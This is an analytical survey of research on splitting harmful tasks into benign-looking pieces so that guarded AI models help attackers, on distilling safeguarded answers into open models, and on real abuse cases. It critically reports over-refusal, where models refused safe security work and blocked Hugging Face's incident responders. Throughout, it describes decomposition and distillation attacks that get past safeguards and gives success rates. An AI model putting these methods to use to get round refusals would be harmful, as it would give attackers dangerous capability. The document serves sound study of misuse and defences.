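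Kothamasu and colleagues selected harmful tasks that could be split, but making the parts look harmless still took extra work. Adding a row to a database is neutral, for example, but it no longer looks neutral when the instruction mentions a false date and an audit log. After GPT-4o had split and reworded the tasks, three separate safety classifiers rated about 97% of the parts as benign. Because of how the tasks were selected, we can't use these results to estimate what share of all harmful tasks could be split.

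A partial answer, from Jones and colleagues' model, is that the harmful parts of a task are no obstacle if an unguarded model can do them. A task resists being split between a guarded and an unguarded model only if some part is both harmful and hard. The guarded model's refusals do the most good on such parts. In the example, refusing one hard part cuts the pair's chance of success from 59% to 20%.

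Mistakes also accumulate when someone joins the parts, as a program's functions may not work together and a forged history may contradict itself. If there are four joins and each works 80% of the time, the pair's chance of success falls to 24%. But the unguarded model working alone in stages would have to make the same joins, so the pair keeps its 81-fold advantage. Kothamasu and colleagues found that when split tasks failed, it was usually because an agent made an error in operating the software, and only in a minority of cases because of a refusal. The protection these errors provide is likely to weaken as agents improve. The decline may not be steady, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer of the split tasks than smaller, older models from the same companies.

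### The price of refusing the parts

A provider that refused anything that might be useful as part of a harmful task would have to refuse even some requests to explain information. Jones and colleagues point out that a model that could only explain information well might still help an adversary by digesting complicated material, such as server logs, for a weaker model. The same skill helps developers fix bugs and spot intruders.

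*CyberDualEval* shows that models that refuse risky security requests can also refuse many safe ones. Saebo and colleagues divided each of 430 security tasks into explaining a flaw, showing that it can be triggered, and turning it into a working attack. They treated explanations as safe and attacks as risky. Demonstrations can be either, so three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4, with higher scores for those that needed less work to become an attack. The researchers counted scores of 3 and 4 as risky. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones.

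Better judgement would reduce that problem, but some of it comes from the requests themselves. When two of the experts scored the same demonstration, they gave it the same score only about half the time, and in 18% of cases they disagreed about whether it was risky at all, even though they had detailed guidelines and averaged more than five years' experience. A model deciding mid-conversation is unlikely to draw a line that satisfies all of them.

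Refusing to supply a part burdens honest users least when hardly anyone but adversaries needs it. But even honest people can send requests that look as if only an attacker would make them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff investigating the break-in submitted the attackers' commands to frontier models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

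The phishing writer has malicious intent and the investigators did not, but the text they submit doesn't show this. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that an attacker could have downloaded just as easily.

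## What happens in experiments when outputs are combined?

The 81-fold advantage in the worked example came from invented numbers. In spring 2024, Jones and colleagues measured the advantage with real models by pairing a guarded model with a weaker one and comparing the pair with each model alone.

In their largest test, the attacker wants a program that works but contains a security flaw to exploit later. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming exercises and three possible flaws for each, for 300 tasks in total. For each task, a guarded model from the Claude 3 family writes sound code for the exercise, with no mention of the flaw, and a weaker open-weight model edits the flaw in. GPT-4 counts the result as a success only if the program works and contains the flaw.

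Each model also tried the tasks alone, both with the whole task in one request and by doing the two steps itself. Comparing these results shows how much working in steps helps without a second model.

| Weaker model | Alone, one request | Alone, two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
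| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus scored 0.0% alone either way, because it refused every time.

Llama 2 70B's success rate rose the most, reaching 42.7% when it edited code that Claude supplied. Most of that increase must come from Claude's better code rather than from fewer refusals. Llama refused 46% of the single requests. When it edited its own code, it refused only 3% of the time but still succeeded on just 3.3% of the tasks.

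The other pairs gained less. Mixtral rose by six points with Opus and not at all with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model. The six-point gain could be chance, since it is about 1.6 standard errors based on the paper's error margins and treating the two rates as independent. Llama 2 13B gained only four points, probably because it refused 84% of the time even when given Claude's code. A pair seems to gain most when the weaker model can and will make the edit but can't write the program. That doesn't explain everything, though, since Mistral 7B and Mixtral did about equally well on their own, yet Mistral 7B gained four times as much from Opus.

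Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge because having experts grade 12,000 outputs would have cost too much. Some of the researchers also struggled to assess the code without a model's help. GPT-4's mistakes may favour the pairs, because Claude writes tidy code and a judge that only reads a program can mistake tidy code for working code. That error could easily account for the pairs' six-point lead with Mixtral, but it would have to be enormous to account for their forty-point lead with Llama.

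### Images, hacking scripts and simulated voters

In the image test, the attacker wanted a realistic nude picture of an adult in a specified scene. DALL-E 3, OpenAI's guarded image generator, drew the scene with the person clothed, and the open-weight Stable Diffusion 1.5 then altered the picture. The researchers, rather than GPT-4, labelled the results, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one.

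The researchers tested 100 scenes of each of three kinds. DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion together succeeded on 14% of everyday activities, 30% of impossible settings such as lunch in space, and 54% of yoga scenes on a beach. Stable Diffusion succeeded on 4%, 2% and 12% when it did both steps alone, and DALL-E 3 alone never exceeded 1%. For the impossible settings and the yoga scenes, the researchers had worded the first request to make the later edit easier, so the differences between the three kinds of scene don't mean much.

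In both these tests, a person had worked out how to divide the task. For 130 hacking tasks, Jones and colleagues left that to the weaker model. It generated three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, a Claude model solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions as examples. With solutions from Claude Opus, Mixtral succeeded on 28 of the 130 tasks instead of 14. Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 2.3% to 5.4%, which is within the margin of error. GPT-4 again judged the results.

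These tasks are no longer a good test of combining models. When other researchers later tried the published examples on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the models didn't refuse them. An attacker doesn't need a second model if the guarded one will do the whole task.

The persuasion test is the weakest of the four. The attacker tries to write tweets that make particular users think worse of a politician. GPT-4 simulated the users from their old tweets, which came from accounts in a Russian disinformation operation, so the test didn't involve real voters even indirectly. Combining Mistral 7B with Claude 3 Opus improved the success rate by 5% when the tweets had to persuade one simulated user and by 33% when they had to persuade two at once. The difference fits the idea that a guarded model helps most with harder tasks. But the test measures only GPT-4's predictions of how fake users would react,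 which are poor evidence about persuasion.

### Splitting compared with jailbreaks

Jones and colleagues made only light attempts to jailbreak the guarded models, so their results don't show whether splitting a task works better than simply attacking the refusal. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, a revised version of their paper on covert adversaries, make that comparison. They define uplift over a set of tasks $T$ as

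$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks that the attacker gets right with the guarded model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the unguarded model gets right when someone asks it directly.

The experiment required questions that guarded models refuse and unguarded models can't answer. The researchers started with WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and used GPT-4.1 to make its questions more harmful. They kept a question only if three strong models gave the same answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the questions met all three criteria, including 50 on biology.

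Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, then played the attacker. It could send the guarded model up to twelve requests per question, and four kinds of jailbreak had the same limit. The last column of the table shows results for an improved version of splitting, for which the researchers trained the small model on harmless questions to divide tasks better.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split |
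|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting requests clearly beat the best jailbreak on GPT-5 and o3. On GPT-4o its lead was about the size of the margin of error, and on the other four models a jailbreak did as well or better. GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than the other models but still helped the attacker a lot when the requests were split. This supports the suspicion that stronger refusals push attackers towards splitting.

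Splitting adds little when a model seldom refuses. The gain on o3-mini was 3.5 points. On the original WMDP questions, which GPT-4.1 readily answers, splitting made the answers less accurate. Gains were also smaller on cybersecurity questions than on biology questions, partly because the models refused fewer cybersecurity questions to begin with. Splitting therefore helps by getting answers from a model that would otherwise refuse, not by improving how it reasons about the question.

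GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused more than half of the smaller requests. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%.

### How much of the gain is real?

GPT-5's rise from 1.3% to 50.6% looks like a gain of 49 points, but this overstates the uplift. WMDP's questions have four options, so blind guessing gets about 25%. GPT-5 scored less than that when asked directly because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. An attacker who meets a refusal can still guess, and Brown and colleagues report that the unguarded model scores near the guessing level. By their own formula, then, GPT-5's uplift is roughly 26 points. If the attacker learned a share $k$ of the answers and guessed the rest, then

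$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.506, \qquad k \approx 0.34,$$

so it is as if splitting had revealed about a third of the answers.

The comparison with jailbreaks has a similar problem. In a split attack, the small model writes the final answer and can guess even when GPT-5 has refused every part, whereas a failed jailbreak scores zero. If GPT-5 refused every question that the best jailbreak got wrong, and the attacker guessed on those, the jailbreak's score would rise from 18.7% to about 39%. Splitting would still lead on GPT-5, but by 12 points instead of 32. The same correction would raise jailbreak scores on the other models wherever a jailbreak ended in a refusal.

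Keeping only the questions that weak models got wrong could also inflate the uplift. Someone who guesses at random among four options answers a question correctly in at most one of five runs about 63% of the time. On the questions kept this way, the guesser's score in those five runs averages 12.5%, but it would return to 25% in new runs. If the researchers had taken their baseline from the filtering runs, the uplift would look about 12 points too high. They report a baseline near chance, so this probably didn't happen.

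The filter matters more when generalizing the result to all harmful questions. Before this last step, 1,227 questions remained, all of which a guarded model had refused. If the weak models had been guessing, about 63% of these would have stayed in, but only the 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity did. The weak models must have known the answers to most of the questions that the guarded model refused, and an attacker has little to gain from splitting those. Whether this makes the experiment misleading depends on the attacker. Someone who can use any of several approaches will choose one the weak model already knows, but someone who needs every step of a single approach will get stuck on the kind of question that survived the filter.

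The answer key is less reliable than an exam's because it consists of answers that three strong models agreed on. If they share a mistake, an attack that repeats it counts as a success. But the questions do seem to test real knowledge, since ten models' scores on them closely follow their scores on established biology tests (a rank correlation of 0.94). The uplift was also similar when stronger open-weight models were used as the attacker.

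### More questions, weaker grading

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, used 600 harmful aims from several fields, a broader base than fifty questions from one field. An open-weight model with its refusals removed split each aim into five questions. Eight other models answered them in unconnected conversations, and the open-weight model assembled the answers. Four AI judges then compared the assembled answers in pairs and picked the one that would be more helpful in practice.

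The eight models answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% outright and answered another 19.2% only in part. Those partial refusals did little to make its assembled answers less useful, and they remained competitive with those of models that refused less. DeepSeek's model refused 11.1% outright, the highest share, and its assembled answers were less useful. An outright refusal leaves part of the assembled answer missing, while a cautious answer often still contains the useful information.

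GPT-5.2 fully answered 79% of the questions here, whereas GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts in the biology test. The models and questions differ, but one would expect this gap if OpenAI puts its strictest safeguards on biology.

Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models tended to produce more useful assembled answers than smaller ones. Liao and colleagues also offer a theorem about this trend. Let $R_n$ be the chance that a model of size $n$ yields a forbidden result when someone assembles its answers to $k$ permitted questions. Let $R^*$ be the same chance for an ideal model that has learned everything in its training data, and $\Delta_i$ a measure of how far the real model's answers to question $i$ are from the ideal model's. Then

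$$|R_n - R^*| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Delta_i}.$$

As models improve, each $\Delta_i$ shrinks and the risk approaches whatever the training data already makes possible. But the bound is too loose to be useful for answers of realistic length. If a model were off by only 0.01 per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), five answers of 300 tokens each would make the bound about 2.7. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound would rule nothing out. The evidence for the trend is the comparison itself, which is limited because judging which of two answers is better doesn't establish whether either would work.

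### Agents that carry out the steps

Kothamasu and colleagues checked whether the harmful result occurred. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 office-software tasks. Each task counts as complete only if all of its listed conditions hold at the end, such as a particular record appearing in a table. Fixed rules check three quarters of the conditions. GPT-4o helps judge the rest, and on a sample it agreed with a human 91% of the time.

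The researchers gave every agent each task twice, once as a single request and once as a series of steps that GPT-4o had split it into. They cleared the conversation after each step, so the agent could see what it had already done only from the files and databases. In the split version, refusing any one step counted as refusing the whole task.

| Agent's model | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
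|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (open-weight) | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Five guarded models that never completed a harmful task when given it whole completed between 43% and 68% of the same tasks when given them in steps. These are the largest effects in any of the experiments, and their grading is the most trustworthy.

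GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored lower partly because they have better safeguards, and they refused a step in about one task in six or seven. After reading the transcripts, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the rest of the difference to overthinking.

Splitting also did more here than avoid refusals. When given whole tasks, Qwen3-Coder-30B refused about a quarter and completed 15.7% of the total, or 21% of those it didn't refuse. If splitting had only avoided refusals, the model should have completed about 21% of the split tasks. It completed 32%, so the smaller steps must have made the work easier too. In the biology test, splitting had made willing models worse. That difference makes sense, because shorter steps help an agent that loses track during a long job, while splitting a multiple-choice question mostly scatters the information needed to answer it.

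It is less clear how much an attacker gains from a guarded model. As a baseline, the researchers gave a small Llama model, modified to no longer refuse requests, the whole tasks but not the split ones. It completed none. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of smaller steps. Jones and colleagues had separated the two by making each weak model do both steps itself.

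The open-weight model GLM-5.3 completed more of the split tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. An attacker who used it instead of GPT-5-mini, the best performer, would have scored about 15 points lower. This rough comparison suggests that, on this kind of office work, the leading companies' guarded models may add fairly little to what a good open-weight model can already do. The 68% measures how easily their refusals can be avoided, not how much capability they add.

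The size of the effect also depends on the tasks, which the researchers had designed to be easy to split. They also ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, a collection of 365 tasks that other researchers had adapted from older tests. On these tasks, splitting raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate from 32.6% to 48.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 31.8% to 44.7%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B's from 29.6% to 50.7%. These gains of 13 to 21 percentage points are probably closer to the effect of splitting a harmful task that wasn't designed to be split.

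### Harmless pictures and harmless words

Harmless things can also become harmful when combined in a single picture. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) assembled 51 pairs of things that are harmless separately but that they judged harmful together, and asked 13 image generators to draw each pair. They label one pair, a child and an arcade, as underage gambling.

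A generator can pass such a test by failing to draw both things, so the researchers report two scores. Let $a$ be the share of pictures that contain both things and $h$ the share that contain both and have the harmful meaning. The plain defence rate is $1 - h$, and the conditional rate is $1 - h/a$, which counts only the pictures that contain both things. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early model, has a respectable plain rate of 58.5%, but it drew both things less than half the time, and its conditional rate is 14.7%. OpenAI's newer GPT-image-2 drew both things 88% of the time, with a plain rate of 16.0% and a conditional rate of 4.2%.

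The paper's headline figure, a plain rate of 1.57% for FLUX.1, is close to circular because Zhang and colleagues used FLUX.1's own pictures to choose the test requests. They discarded requests whose pictures didn't show the intended pair or the intended harm, so FLUX.1 was bound to fail on the rest. The results for the other generators are more informative, but they still depend on which pictures were labeled harmful, and many people would see nothing wrong with a picture of a child in an arcade.

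Spreading the combination over several inputs didn't make GPT-image-2 easier to misuse. Its plain defence rate rose to 33.2% when the researchers gave it two harmless pictures to merge, and to 69.9% when they gave it a picture of one thing and asked it to add the other. Much of the second increase came from failed edits, but the conditional defence rates also rose, to 22.8% for merging and 26.9% for adding.

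Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) compare such routes more systematically in *UniSAFE*. For each intended harmful result, they wrote a version for every route, including a series of edits in which each request looks innocent. Three AI judges rated the outputs, and their scores had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human raters. The table gives the share of harmful outputs for the two commercial systems and one of the open-weight systems.

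| Route | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | OmniGen2 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from a written request | 26.4% | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| Edit of a given picture | 29.0% | 51.6% | 44.9% |
| Two pictures combined | 34.8% | 43.5% | 26.1% |
| Successive edits | 31.3% | 53.9% | 17.4% |
| Text from a written request | 6.2% | 36.4% | 44.3% |
| Text from a question with a picture | 12.7% | 36.0% | 34.6% |

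The indirect routes were at most ten points worse than a written request for the commercial systems, and some were no worse for Gemini. Lee and colleagues had kept even the written requests from being too openly harmful, which narrows the gap. The order is reversed for OmniGen2, probably because it has few safeguards to get around and struggles with more complicated tasks. GPT-5's safeguards are much weaker for pictures than for text on every route, and that difference is larger than any between the routes.

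Some tests pair a harmless question with a harmless picture and look at the written answer. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses two such collections, SIUO and part of HoliSafe. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) trained one small model on 1,400 examples and raised its share of safe answers on SIUO from 26.3% to 69.5%. But SIUO includes accidents as well as misuse. In one case, a freezing person asks for somewhere warm to put their hands, and the picture shows an open fire.

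In most of these tests, the model receives both halves of the combination and produces the harmful result itself, so its maker could in principle train it to notice the harmful combination, or check the finished picture. The bookkeeper's chatbot, by contrast, never receives the other pieces. Successive edits come closest to his method, but even there one provider has the whole series.

### From a graded output to a harmed person

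A program plays the attacker in all the experiments with split requests. It follows a strategy the researchers fixed in advance, whereas a person could spot a bad answer and ask again, or lose patience and give up. None of the experiments compares people who have a guarded model with people who have only a search engine and an unguarded one, so the reported uplift is to another model. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model can stand in for an unskilled person, but call it an imperfect substitute.

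The attackers also faced fewer obstacles from providers than a criminal might. Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation between steps to imitate someone who uses several accounts, but their agents didn't have to open those accounts, pay for them or replace them after a ban. The success rates therefore describe what the models will do for an attacker whose accounts haven't been suspended. A real attacker could lose access halfway through a fraud, which may then be worth nothing.

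All the experiments stopped before anyone could be hurt. Nobody submitted the flawed programs to a software project, where a reviewer might have caught them. The biology test involved choosing correct answers, not laboratory work, the political tweets were shown only to GPT-4, and the victims in DecompBench are entries in a test database. Later obstacles such as code review can reduce the uplift without changing the ratio between the pair's success rate and the weak model's. If reviewers caught 95% of the flawed programs from either source, Llama 2 70B's success rate would fall from 2.0% to 0.1%, and the pair's from 42.7% to 2.1%. The pair would still succeed 21 times as often, but its uplift would fall from 41 percentage points to two.

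## Can harmless answers train a more dangerous model?

The attackers in those experiments had to return to the guarded model for every new task, so a ban would have stopped them. The bookkeeper could avoid that dependence by training a small open-weight model on the chatbot's answers. Developers call this further training fine-tuning, or distillation when a stronger model (the teacher) supplies the examples for a weaker one (the student). AI companies regularly use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models.

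The bookkeeper's student model learned to write interview answers by training on interview answers. It would be more worrying if a student model got better at something its teacher refuses to do after training only on answers about other subjects.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, tested this possibility on chemical weapons in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*. They collected answers to harmless chemistry questions, in most experiments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and left out substances that a model had rated as useful for weapons. They used these answers to train open-weight models that other people had already altered to stop refusing. They then gave the trained models eight weapons tasks that Anthropic had earlier used to test its Constitutional Classifiers.

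### How much of the gap did training close?

The researchers report the "performance gap recovered" (PGR). Let $m(W)$ be the score of the weak open-weight model before training, $m(F)$ its score after fine-tuning, and $m(S)$ the score of the strong model with its refusals bypassed. Then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}.$$

Suppose the open-weight model scores 4 out of 20 before training and 8 afterwards, while the unrestricted frontier model scores 14 (these numbers are invented). The training has recovered $(8-4)/(14-4)$, or 40%, of the gap. If a newer frontier model scores 19, the same trained model has recovered only 27% of the new gap, although it is no less dangerous than before. The percentage also doesn't show whether a score of 8 is enough to help anyone.

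The best student, Llama 3.3 70B, recovered an average of 38.8% of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet across the eight tasks, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, recovered 24.7%. Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained each model on its own answers and, separately, on open chemistry textbooks. Neither helped much, and in some cases the model got worse, so most of the gain must have come from Claude's answers. But the textbooks only went up to undergraduate level, so more advanced public material might have helped as much as Claude's answers did.

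### Why the grading matters

In chemistry, one wrong temperature or solvent can make a whole procedure useless. The earlier way of grading these tasks counted technical keywords, which doesn't catch such errors. Kaunismaa and colleagues instead had a model compare each answer with reference answers, one stage of the procedure at a time, and score it from 0 to 8.

The researchers checked both methods against chemical-weapons experts, who read 120 pairs of answers to four of the tasks and picked the answer in each pair that was more likely to work. The comparison method agreed with the experts 88% of the time and keyword counting 75%. Picking the longer answer agreed 72% of the time, so counting keywords was hardly better than measuring length. When the researchers planted mistakes in good answers, the comparison method lowered the score for 50.9% of them and keyword counting for 10.5%.

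Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap when answers were scored by keyword counting, instead of the headline 38.8%. The keywords came from another Claude model's answers, so a student model trained on Claude probably scores higher just for using similar wording.

Even the better method missed about half of the planted mistakes, so its scores are more useful for ranking answers than for deciding whether any of them would work. The strong model is also a modest standard. When the researchers graded tasks based on published, expert-checked procedures for harmless substances, the procedures scored 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.6 and Llama 0.8. A student that closed 39% of the gap between the two models on these tasks would score about 1.5, a third of the published procedures' score. The 40% result is good evidence that harmless answers can transfer a harmful skill, but it doesn't mean that the student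 could guide someone to a working weapon.

### What makes the student better

A stronger teacher helped most. With Claude 4 Opus as the teacher, the same Llama model recovered 71.1% of the gap, still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The students improved with each successive Anthropic and OpenAI teacher the researchers tried. An open-weight model can therefore become more dangerous after its release, even if its files stay the same, because another company releases a more capable model, even one with safeguards.

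More data also helped. On some tasks the gains levelled off early, while on others they continued up to the largest amount tested.

The training subject also had to be close to the target. Harmless material from the closest subject recovered 33.7% of the gap and material from a neighbouring one 28.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. The four more distant subjects, which included biology, recovered between 7% and 17%. The answers in these distant subjects had about the same length and format as the others, so most of the gain can't have come from imitating Claude's style. This is fairly good news for defenders, because a provider could remove most of the gain by restricting only a narrow band of harmless knowledge. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond chemistry. In slides for a conference talk, Kaunismaa and colleagues list fields that depend more on factual knowledge,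 such as biology, as untested.

The student models seem to have gained skill more than facts. On one task, Llama never named a correct way of making the substance before training but did so in 11% of its answers afterwards. On another, its rate fell from 23% to zero. With 40 answers per task, these changes amount to only about four and nine answers. The trained model was generally at least as good as the untrained one at using correct information that the researchers supplied.

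### What the safeguards achieved

The researchers also trained Llama on answers about chemical weapons, which a working safeguard would have withheld, to see what difference refusals make. This model recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for the model trained on harmless answers. Safeguards that withheld every harmful answer would have removed about a third of the gain. That reduction is useful, but switching the teacher from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus added more than the safeguards would have removed.

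A stricter filter did no better. Kaunismaa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the demonstration version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had held up well against jailbreaks. It refused 99.92% of their first set of harmless chemistry questions. A different set of harmless questions got enough answers to train the student, which recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for a student trained on answers from an unfiltered Claude model. The filter blocked almost all honest questions about making a chemical but gave essentially no protection against this attack. To stop it, the provider would have had to block everyday subjects as well.

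Red-teaming the teacher wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model was right to give every answer. Testing the student would reveal it, but the teacher's maker may never learn that the student exists. According to Kaunismaa and colleagues, the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered attacks on a company's own models and theft of the model files, but not the use of permitted answers to train someone else's model. That may be changing. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats unauthorised distillation as a safety issue.

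### Copying on an industrial scale

Competitors distill models on a far larger scale than anything in the experiment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese AI developers of training on Claude's answers without permission. It gives the total number of exchanges (a request and its reply) for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main target |
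|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long agent tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Reasoning |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, later also hacking skills |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Coding and conversation data |

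The totals cover periods too different in length to rank the developers. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it accumulated in two weeks, while Moonshot's took about three months. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported 16 million exchanges by three developers. Copying has probably grown since then, though better detection could account for part of the increase in detected exchanges.

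Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in the accusation. In a joint advisory from September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accuse five of the seven companies and StepFun of copying American models. After Anthropic made an earlier accusation against Alibaba in June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime. He called the accusation an attempt to hold back China's progress and said that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common but objects to the fake accounts, stolen payment details and lack of permission.

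Most of this copying was for general ability, because customers pay for models that reason, write software and carry out long tasks. By Anthropic's account, only Zhipu sought a skill with an obvious harmful use. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it built hacking exercises from public data on software flaws and collected solutions from another American company's best model, with Claude Opus 4.6 grading them. It had tried Claude Fable first, but Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, so it switched to the other two models, whose safeguards it considered weaker. Fable's safeguards therefore protected Fable's own skills but didn't stop Zhipu from collecting solutions from another model. Defenders also use hacking skills, and Anthropic doesn't allege that Zhipu wanted to attack anyone.

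Training a student model on Claude's answers to improve its general ability can still contribute to harm if the student's maker releases it as an open-weight model, because Claude's filters and account rules don't apply to the student. The person who misuses it may have no connection to the person who collected the answers, who may have meant no harm.

Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. This could be true even though distant subjects helped little with chemical weapons in the experiment, because the companies copied millions of exchanges, often including Claude's step-by-step reasoning, whereas the experiment used thousands of ordinary answers. But Anthropic does not give the size of the effect. It also gives no scores for the Chinese models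 with and without Claude's answers, so nobody can work out how much of the gap the copying closed.

### What could stop it, and who would pay?

A provider can look for bulk use. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions that carry the traffic of a whole business. Honest customers, such as a researcher running a large evaluation or a firm working through its archive, can show the same patterns.

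Simple limits per account would also miss much of the copying. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Many ordinary users would exceed a limit that low. Anthropic therefore tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them. This is more promising against companies than against one person with a harmful aim. The experiment needed only thousands of answers, which a single business customer could collect in the normal course of work.

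Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive. Anthropic can require them when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail. Most customers never face a check, but those who do must hand over personal documents, which some honest people can't or won't do. Checks don't help when the copier uses a real customer's stolen credentials, which Anthropic says is common. They also don't reveal what someone intends to do with harmless answers, though they may deter people who fear being traced later.

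Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which only vetted users get a model's full scientific ability. If the restricted subjects were narrow, this could protect against the attack they tested. Students, hobbyists and small firms without a recognised institution behind them would lose the most access to harmless knowledge.

The provider can also make its answers less useful for training. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the original, so honest users also see less of how it reached an answer. This protects the reasoning that the companies were after, but it wouldn't have stopped Kaunismaa and colleagues, who trained on ordinary answers. The three agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the replies to suspected copiers. This is a bad idea unless detection is very accurate, because a customer wrongly suspected of copying may rely on a worse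 answer without finding out, whereas a customer who is refused can complain or go elsewhere.

The remaining option is to act on the student. Inspecting its training data would reveal little, since the data is harmless. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a separate problem that inspection can also miss, in which an unsafe teacher passes on bad habits through filtered data. A developer has to test the trained model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such a test from August 2025. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its threshold for high biological risk.

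A test like this goes out of date, because a later and stronger teacher can improve the same student, and nobody can recall files that people have already downloaded. A cautious rule would therefore let a developer release a model only if it stayed well below the danger threshold after the worst training the testers could devise. A larger safety margin would mean weaker models for everyone else, including defenders such as the investigators at Hugging Face. If only some countries adopted the rule, attackers could still download stronger models released elsewhere.

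## What do documented cases of abuse show?

The experiments stopped before anyone could be hurt, so only real cases can show what happens after that point. Most of the public record of such cases comes from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports that describe accounts they have banned, what the users asked for, and what investigators could learn about the results.

### Several models in one operation

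A Russian operation that OpenAI calls Stop News makes propaganda videos for African audiences. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the operators began their most elaborate videos by having ChatGPT write a script in Russian. They cut the script into two-sentence pieces, asked ChatGPT to turn each piece into a prompt for a video generator, and then had it translate the whole script into French. The pictures apparently came from another company's model, which OpenAI couldn't identify.

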